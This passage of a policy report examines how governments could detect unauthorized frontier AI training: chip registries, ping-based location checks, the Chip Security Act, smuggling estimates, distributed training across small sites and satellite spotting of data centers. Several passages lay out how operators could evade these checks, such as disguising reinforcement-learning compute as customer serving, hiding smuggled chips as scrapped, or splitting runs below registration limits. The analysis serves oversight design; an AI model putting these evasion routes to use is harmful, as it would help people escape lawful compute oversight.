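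No frontier data center appears to have piloted any of these methods for a regulator, but the field is growing. Over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to work on re-running, physical sensors and related checks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

### Reinforcement learning looks like serving users

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor what worked. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing and is physically the same activity as answering customers. Rahman and Tajdari don't include this kind of run in their list of ordinary training jobs, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would stop it.

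This matters for California's threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold only because of another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. If 80 percent of that added work goes to generating attempts, a regulator that counts only what looks like training will find 9.4 × 10^25 operations and wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold.

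Two clues could still reveal such a run. The first is repeated large transfers to servers that supposedly serve customers. Chips that generate attempts need updated weights again and again, whereas a server answering customers can keep the same model for weeks. A developer could make this less obvious by sending updates less often or sending only the changes. The second clue is that the chips are busy generating text but little of it leaves the data center, because the attempts don't go to customers. Companies also generate text to test models and create training data, so a regulator would still need to re-run some of the work to check the operator's explanation.

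## Chip registries and location checks

Power probes and network taps work only at sites that officials know about. To learn whether chips have gone anywhere else, officials need to know how many exist, who holds them and where. A chip registry is an official list of AI chips that gives each one's unique number, holder and address. The holder must update the entry after selling, moving or scrapping the chip. Most countries keep similar records of cars. As of December 2026, no government appears to run an AI chip registry, although *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, suggested a central one to support export controls.

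### From the factory to the scrapyard

Private companies already hold most of the information a registry would need. The manufacturer, usually TSMC, knows how many chips it made for each designer. The designer, such as Nvidia, gives each chip an identity, but often doesn't sell it directly to the company that will use it. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that a chip might pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user. Each of these companies may know only its own supplier and customer.

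| Stage | Typical record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Number of chips made for each designer | Manufacturer and designer |
| Testing | Each chip's serial number or built-in identity | Designer |
| Server assembly | Which chips went into which server | Server manufacturer |
| Sale | Invoices and delivery addresses | Distributors and resellers |
| Export | Customs declaration and any license | Customs agencies and BIS |
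| Use | Equipment inventory | Data center owner |
| Resale | Private contract | Buyer and seller |
| Disposal | Recycler's certificate, if there is one | Last owner and recycler |

A registry would combine these records so officials could check the totals. Suppose factories ship a million chips in a year, and a year later owners report holding 975,000 and having scrapped 15,000. The other 10,000 would be unaccounted for, enough to fill the hidden facility in the third test case.

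A careful smuggler would keep the missing chips from showing up in the registry. The company that bought them could keep listing them at its declared address after they had gone, or report them as scrapped. If owners normally scrap 1 percent of a million chips a year, smuggled chips could be hidden among the 10,000 reported as scrapped. A registry records where each chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there.

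US officials currently do this for only a small share of exported chips. According to Feldgoise, BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Officials have also secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered high-risk, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers can reveal a detour on the way to the buyer, but they are less useful once someone has unpacked the servers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

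### How many chips have gone missing?

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate that Tavenner cites. She equates this to one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. If all of the chips were H100s, they would fill 45 facilities the size of the one in the third test case. Together they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six and a half days at 40 percent utilization.

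Researchers start such estimates from known cases. Indictments and news investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and adding those up gives a minimum. The research groups Epoch AI and CNAS then used statistical models to estimate how much smuggling has gone undetected. The total depends heavily on the undetected share. Known schemes involving 100,000 chips, for example, would imply a total of 200,000 if half of all smuggling is undetected and a million if 90 percent is.

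Other estimates are similar in scale but differ on the exact number. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion for 2024 alone. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China implies a stock larger than 450,000, because that much power would run 750,000 chips even if each used 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. However, this estimate is more recent and isn't limited to chips smuggled in those two years.

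It is easier to establish how the chips get there. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three likely pathways: purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

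These are estimates of export violations, and most of the chips may be used for work that no training law would forbid. They still matter for such a law because they show how many chips can go untracked even when the seller, the buyer's government and the US government all have some means of checking.

### What a ping can prove

Location verification is any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. The method that has attracted the most interest measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or ping. It works as follows:

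1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from that chip and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum but only about 200 in the glass of a fiber-optic cable. Since the message has to go there and back,

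maximum distance ≈ 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a server in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run in a straight line and network equipment adds delay. Several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers from Shenzhen in southern China. A signal through fiber needs at least 26 milliseconds to go from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If the chips answer a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, they are within 200 kilometers of it and can't be in China. If they take 30 milliseconds, they could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a slow network.

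An operator can delay a chip's answer to make the chip look farther away, but can't make the answer arrive faster than the signal can travel. Pings therefore work well for proving that a chip is in a permitted place, but not that it is in a forbidden one. Because radio links carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, a cautious regulator would assume a signal speed of 300 kilometers per millisecond. The 10-millisecond answer would then put the chip within 1,500 kilometers.

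Location checks are precise enough for most borders but not all. A data center in northern Vietnam, 150 kilometers from China, would have to respond to a nearby server within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a location in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so pings can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. Pings also can't show who is using a chip. In the split rental, all 100,000 chips would respond from the locations the cloud providers had reported.

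The method's main technical weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A computer in a permitted country could then answer in the chip's place. Since each chip has its own key, extracting keys from 10,000 chips would take far more work than extracting one, and anyone who noticed two machines using the same identity would have strong evidence of fraud. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

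### Pings compared with inspections

CSET's Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods in a 2026 study, which Feldgoise explained to Tavenner. They sorted them into five groups:

- physical inspections, in which someone visits the site;
- mail-in inspections of selected chips;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, which keep track of an owner's equipment;
- geolocation, which includes pings, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

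To be effective, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the other methods failed on security, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Satellite positioning, for instance, is much more precise than a ping, but IAPS considers its signals easier to fake.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated the cost of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and pings, and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

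Checking chips' locations by ping is plausibly cheaper than inspecting them in person, because a server can ping a million chips for little more than it costs to ping a thousand, while inspectors have to travel to every site. If a visit cost $20,000, inspecting 2,000 foreign data centers once would cost $40 million. IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That doesn't include investigating the chips that fail to answer properly, which would probably cost more than the pings.

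Feldgoise recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results, but they can also fail. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, notes that smugglers can pass an audit by showing inspectors non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. A ping exposes the replicas because they have no key to sign an answer with.

The ranking also depends on what the methods are used for. CSET judged them as tools for export control, where officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, but officials enforcing a rule against unauthorized training would need to know which building the chip is in.

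### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud companies

Nvidia has built a system that can report where its chips are. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* described it in December 2025 as an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia now offers the system as Fleet Intelligence. According to the company, a small program on each server sends data about the chips to a cloud service, which keeps an inventory, monitors the chips' health and uses cryptography to check their integrity.

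On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neocloud providers outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia describes the system as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

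Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. That is far fewer than the 450,000 that smugglers may have taken to China in two years, and no more than the single lab in the first test case owns. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. It is also unclear whether BIS will get any of the data outside an audit.

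The requirement covers the right kind of company, since neoclouds in Southeast Asia are at the center of several recent smuggling allegations. But it relies on customers to provide evidence about themselves, and Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to cut off. Nvidia didn't say in its announcement whether the required version measures delay. If that version only keeps an inventory, it belongs to a group of tools that CSET found insufficiently secure.

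In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Fleet Intelligence helps detect smuggling but that no company can stop it alone. He said he hadn't believed that the Singapore company Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May, would make location checks a legal duty rather than a seller's policy. The House has its own version. Later drafts gave the government more time and companies more choice.

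| Version | Deadline for the Commerce Department | What chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 180 days after enactment | A mechanism that verifies location |
| August 2025 | One year | A mechanism that permits location verification |
| March 2026 | One year | A mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |

The first row comes from the text on congress.wiki, and the second from an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March 2026 text. According to the think tank American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that text 42 to 0.

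Under the March text, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so it doesn't have to be on the chip. Rehman reads the text as letting the Commerce Department choose among these. Periodic audits at the buyer's site could be enough. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed pings and, under certain conditions, regular certifications by American companies that all their chips were accounted for.

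Under the act, companies would hold the location data. They would have to notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for AI Safety. The act therefore wouldn't create a government registry, and officials couldn't check totals across sellers.

The act may soon become law. Its supporters are trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate negotiators planned to include it in their version along with two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House passed its own defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), so the two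 chambers had to agree on a common text.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed to attach three export-control bills to that text (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Given the July list, the Chip Security Act is very probably one of them. Congress expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. The location provisions could differ from the March version.

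### Security, trade and who pays

The chip industry has opposed the act since 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could implement tracking. Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account, but its November announcement makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible for newer chips.

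Part of the feasibility objection still holds. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to combine location checks with the identity checks that the November rule requires of data centers. It does little to undermine location checks themselves, because a chip in China is an export control problem whoever uses it.

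Critics also worry about security. Any program that reports from inside a data center gives attackers something new to exploit, and a database of a company's chip locations would interest thieves and foreign intelligence services. Opponents have compared the act with the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety replies that the act requires no such backdoor. A ping needs only a signed answer to a random number, which reveals nothing to the server about the chip's work. A regulator could therefore reduce the risk by requiring only pings, without the wider monitoring that Fleet Intelligence does.

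The trade objection is more about what customers believe than what the technology does. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia fears that foreign buyers will lose trust in its products, which could reduce its market share. Beijing has called the three chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Buyers with nothing to hide might still prefer an equally fast chip that doesn't report to a foreign company. The risk to sales will grow as competitors catch up, but it would shrink if other chip-making countries adopted the same requirement.

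### Older chips and chips that go silent

A training run that started now could finish before the act's requirement took effect. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. The hidden facility in the third test case needs 293 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so it could finish more than two months before that deadline. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, makes a similar complaint about the deadlines. She also objects that the audits must be "periodic" but not random, which could give an operator time to move chips before the auditors arrive. The department could fix both problems by acting early and requiring surprise audits in its rules.

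Chips that are already abroad are harder to cover. The duty applies when someone exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so it wouldn't automatically cover a chip that stays where it is. A smuggler who already has 10,000 H100s has no reason to install an update. Honest owners could add checks to many older chips, because IAPS found that a ping system can consist entirely of software. Fleet Intelligence runs on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). But Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the signed self-reports only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so an H100 might appear in the inventory without proof that the responses come from that chip.

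A diverted chip can also stop responding to location checks. Some lawful chips will fail to respond too, because they are switched off, behind a firewall that blocks outside messages, or in a secure data center with no internet connection. A missing response therefore doesn't prove that a chip was diverted, but it helps officials decide where to look. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that location checks would separate the chips that smugglers very probably haven't touched from the ones worth investigating.

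Suppose the United States has exported a million chips with location checks, and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them, all of which stop responding. If 3 percent of the other 990,000 also fail to respond for innocent reasons, officials have about 39,700 unresponsive chips, of which about one in four has been diverted. If an inspector instead picked chips at random from the whole million, only one in a hundred would be diverted. The odds improve further if officials look at groups, since 10,000 chips from one buyer are unlikely to stop responding in the same week by accident.

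When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, someone still has to follow up. BIS has few inspectors for the number of chips abroad, and according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, no system exists for accrediting private auditors to help. A stronger measure would be a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives permission to continue, but the Chip Security Act doesn't require one.

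### Chips that never leave the United States

All versions of the act apply only to exports and to transfers abroad. They do not cover chips that an American company buys and installs in Texas, or chips that a Chinese company buys for its operations in the United States, a purchase BISI says is legal. The act would place no new duty on the lab running the undeclared job, or on the operator of a hidden facility who diverted chips from one American address to another.

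Extending pings to domestic chips would have limited value because they are accurate to 20 miles at best. An owner could move a chip to an unreported warehouse across Dallas, and the pings would still place it in the Dallas area. A domestic registry would have to rely more on owners' signed statements, sellers' records and physical counts. Counting is practical even for large sites. At eight chips to a server, 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers, and inspectors could have a random sample of them sign a message on the spot. If 5 percent of the servers were missing or fake, checking 60 of the listed positions at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

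## Registration thresholds and training spread over many small sites

A domestic registry would need a minimum cluster size below which owners are exempt. University labs, startups and ordinary businesses also own AI chips, and requiring all of them to register, file updates and admit inspectors would burden many people who could never train a frontier model. But anyone planning a secret training run can look up the threshold and use clusters that fall below it.

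For a run at a single site, the choice is mostly arithmetic. Suppose officials want to be sure that no exempt cluster could reach a compute threshold within a year. The largest cluster they can exempt is

compute threshold ÷ FLOP that one chip performs in a year.

At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in a year therefore takes about 8,000 H100s, while 10^25 takes 800 and 10^24 takes 80. Almost no university has 8,000 H100s, so a registry based on California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt nearly all universities. But 80 H100s fit in ten servers, and a research institute or midsize company might well own that many.

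The strictest proposal, a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets the limit at 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), they wanted a limit that no ordinary individual would cross by accident. Businesses could cross it easily, since a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 288,000, and the limit is 253,440. As chips get faster, the same limit will cover more ordinary machines.

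A higher registration threshold spares the owners of smaller clusters, but it relies on each site working alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and concluded that nobody could settle the question yet. A main reason was that small sites can pool their chips. Ten clusters of 8,000 H100s, each exempt under a 10,000-chip threshold, could together finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks if splitting the work across sites did not slow it down.

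### How distant sites train one model

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which is impractical over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model with 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years to train this way over a typical home connection.

Low-communication training avoids most of the exchanges between sites. In the basic version, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data for many steps. The sites then average the changes to their weights and continue from the same updated weights. DiLoCo, a 2023 method, allowed up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Later methods also compress the updates.

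Spreading training over many sites wastes compute because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and their average is worse than what one tightly connected cluster would have produced. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single one.

Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is the largest public training run spread over many small sites. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did, with no more than 20 contributing at a time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sites trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds synchronizing, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, reached about 82 percent with a much smaller model.

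The finished model has about 72 billion weights and scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 percent. Llama did better on five of the seven tests compared, and the two models were trained on different data, so the scores show only that the models are roughly comparable. Clark (2026) judged in *ImportAI 449* that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

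Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly five times the lower EU threshold, about half the level at which the draft treaty would ban training, and roughly 1/200 of California's threshold. The organizers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, so every site would have had to register under the treaty's registration limit.

A registry of AI chips would have missed most of a later, smaller run. *Agora* (2026) describes 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, who trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days. By the usual formula, the training took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, 5 percent of Covenant's total.

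At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, but their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, the gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen within the decade, because volunteer projects would struggle to gather enough chips. A company evading a law could buy the chips, but it would have to hide them.

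### What would it cost to stay under the limit?

Rahman, also at MIRI, tested the institute's own treaty by building a simulator of such an operation. Every site stays within the 16-H100 limit on computing speed and has an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits per second, and the operator has up to 740 days. The simulator finds the cheapest hardware that does as much useful training as a given amount of compute would at a single site.

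| Target | Hardware cost | Efficient single-site run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first tenfold increase in compute multiplies the cost by about 19, and the second by more than 120. A wealthy individual could pay for the smallest run, but few organizations besides governments and the largest technology companies could afford the biggest.

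Most of the efficiency loss at 10^26 operations comes from two sources. The simulator's efficiency figures imply that the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations to do the work of 10^26 at one site. The sites also have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, so the operator has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. A well-run data center could train an equally good model with about 2 × 10^25 operations. However, California's law counts all operations, useful or not, so the operator would cross the law's threshold long before getting 10^26 operations' worth of training.

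At roughly $50,000 per installed chip, $3.8 billion buys about 76,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a single data center in under six weeks. No developer would spread these chips over many small sites to save money, so doing so makes sense only for someone who expects the authorities to stop a normal run.

These estimates are less reliable for larger runs. A run of 10^24 FLOP uses about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B did, and a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 200 times as much. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. A more pessimistic value for one factor cuts the estimated effective compute of a 2,000-site run by 49 percent.

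Some of the simulator's errors could favor the operator. It originally assumed 16-fold compression of updates, but Covenant-72B achieved 146-fold with little loss. Other assumptions could work against the operator, since the simulator assumes unlimited good training data and two years without discovery. Getting the same compute in six months would take at least four times the hardware. The $1.6 million figure is therefore fairly solid, while the $3.8 billion figure is closer to an educated guess.

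### Looking for the pieces

The draft treaty covers a training run spread over many small sites, because its definition of a cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together". The BIS rule on linked data centers works similarly. The difficulty is proving that a small site is part of a larger cluster, since, as MIRI points out, an owner whose site is discovered can deny it.

Rahman rated six countermeasures. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

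| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory criterion | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

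In the simulator, cutting each site's connection from 100 megabits per second to 10 raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits per second and uploads at 57, so the government would have to slow down the whole country's internet to impose that limit. The bandwidth limits that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested avoid this problem only because a regulator would apply them to chips at a known site.

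Monitoring internet traffic is less intrusive but probably wouldn't work. Encryption hides the content, and each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, which doesn't stand out among millions of homes and offices. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that internet providers could still look for suspicious traffic patterns, but concedes that a competent adversary might evade detection and that intelligence agencies may have to find the sites.

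Adding a memory criterion is more practical. A limit on computing speed alone lets an operator choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, so each site can hold a larger and better model. Rahman proposed also counting a cluster as large if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The largest model that fits at an unregistered site would then shrink from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. To train a model of equal quality, the operator would need about five times as many sites, and the cost at 10^25 FLOP would rise by roughly 50 percent, from $31 million to about $46 million. MIRI has added the criterion to the draft treaty.

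An extra $15 million won't stop a determined company. The criterion doesn't raise the price of the 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP runs, because the cheapest hardware for them in the simulator already fits within the memory limit. It helps mainly by increasing the number of sites, since each additional site needs a lease, a power connection and someone to install and repair the machines.

If each site independently has a 1 percent chance of coming to the authorities' attention, the chance that they find at least one is 63 percent with 100 sites, as in the fourth test case, and over 99 percent with 500. One site can expose the rest, because it may contain a copy of the model along with invoices, contractors' names and network records. Investigators would have to use this evidence quickly and act against several sites at once, since newer training methods let a run continue after losing some of its sites.

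Chip registries help against scattered training runs, which waste computing power and so require more chips than an ordinary developer would need. Rahman estimates the extra cost at about threefold for 10^25 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers, because a government could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips.

A law could require sellers to report even small sales of AI chips, but require monitoring only for owners of larger clusters. A university with 16 chips would appear in a seller's report and have no further obligations. A group of related buyers that acquired 76,000 chips would stand out in the reports, even if they never put more than 16 in one building. The registry would still miss consumer graphics cards and any chips sold before it began.

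### How fast does a fixed threshold lose coverage?

Even if officials could find every large training run, the threshold for "large" would go out of date as developers find better training methods and data. Researchers call these improvements algorithmic progress.

Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Suppose lawmakers choose 10^26 FLOP because models trained at that scale have a dangerous skill. After *t* years, a developer can produce the same skill with

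10^26 ÷ (yearly improvement)^*t* FLOP.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 14 months |

At the middle rate, the compute needed to train the same skill falls below California's threshold almost immediately and reaches the level banned by the draft treaty in two years. On Rahman's figures, the hardware cost of hiding the run by spreading it over many sites would also drop, from $3.8 billion to roughly $31 million after one year and $1.6 million after two.

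It is very uncertain how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold for models that catch up with an existing capability. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed. Much of the difference may come from better data, which Gundlach's figure leaves out. A law on training compute loses coverage whether the gains come from data or algorithms, because both reduce the number of operations a developer needs.

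Small secret runs may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. In one comparison Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a developer who moves to a much smaller run loses part of the gain. But the evidence is limited, since even the largest of these experiments would take one H100 less than an hour.

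Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that a threshold on training compute may not capture. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three: letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. California's law counts fine-tuning toward the total, but such a small addition rarely pushes a model over the threshold.

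A fixed threshold still covers the most advanced models. The compute behind the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so more of them cross 10^26 over time. But smaller developers can match the capabilities of older frontier models while staying below the threshold. A fixed threshold is therefore adequate for a law meant to monitor the leading labs, but not for one meant to stop a particular capability from spreading.

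Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but the registry would then have to cover smaller and smaller clusters. With tenfold annual progress, the largest cluster they could safely exempt would fall from 8,000 H100s to 800 after one year, 80 after two and 8, a single server, after three. With twofold progress, the same decline would take ten years. Barnett expects rules based on compute to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for instance when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods to delay that point. Such research is harder to police than hardware because officials would have to track what researchers are working on.

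## Finding undeclared data centers from outside

A chip registry can list only the chips that someone reports. If an operator leaves 10,000 chips off it, officials have to find the building that houses them, often before they have any legal reason to enter it. An undeclared data center holds enough AI chips to fall under a rule, but nobody has reported it to the authorities. It needs electricity, gives off heat and takes up space, all of which outsiders can look for.

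### Recognizing an AI data center

From above, a large data center looks much like a warehouse, with a wide, flat, pale roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features that together distinguish it. Cooling units, usually boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup diesel generators line its walls, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. A building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

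Analysts can also estimate a site's power use from its cooling equipment, which has to remove nearly all the heat that the chips produce. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an implausible 1.5 gigawatts.

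Construction is easier to monitor than operation because it changes the landscape for months. In April 2025 the developer Khazna said it had finished the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists found that a satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, which would give officials plenty of warning. But an operator that moves into an existing building needs much less time. In 2024 xAI turned a former appliance factory in Memphis into its Colossus data center in about four months.

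### From cooling towers to a shipping container

All of these signs are weaker at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of three sizes with the ordinary buildings around them.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else similar equipment is common | Data centers worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings | 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW |
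| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers | Ordinary shops and offices | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW |

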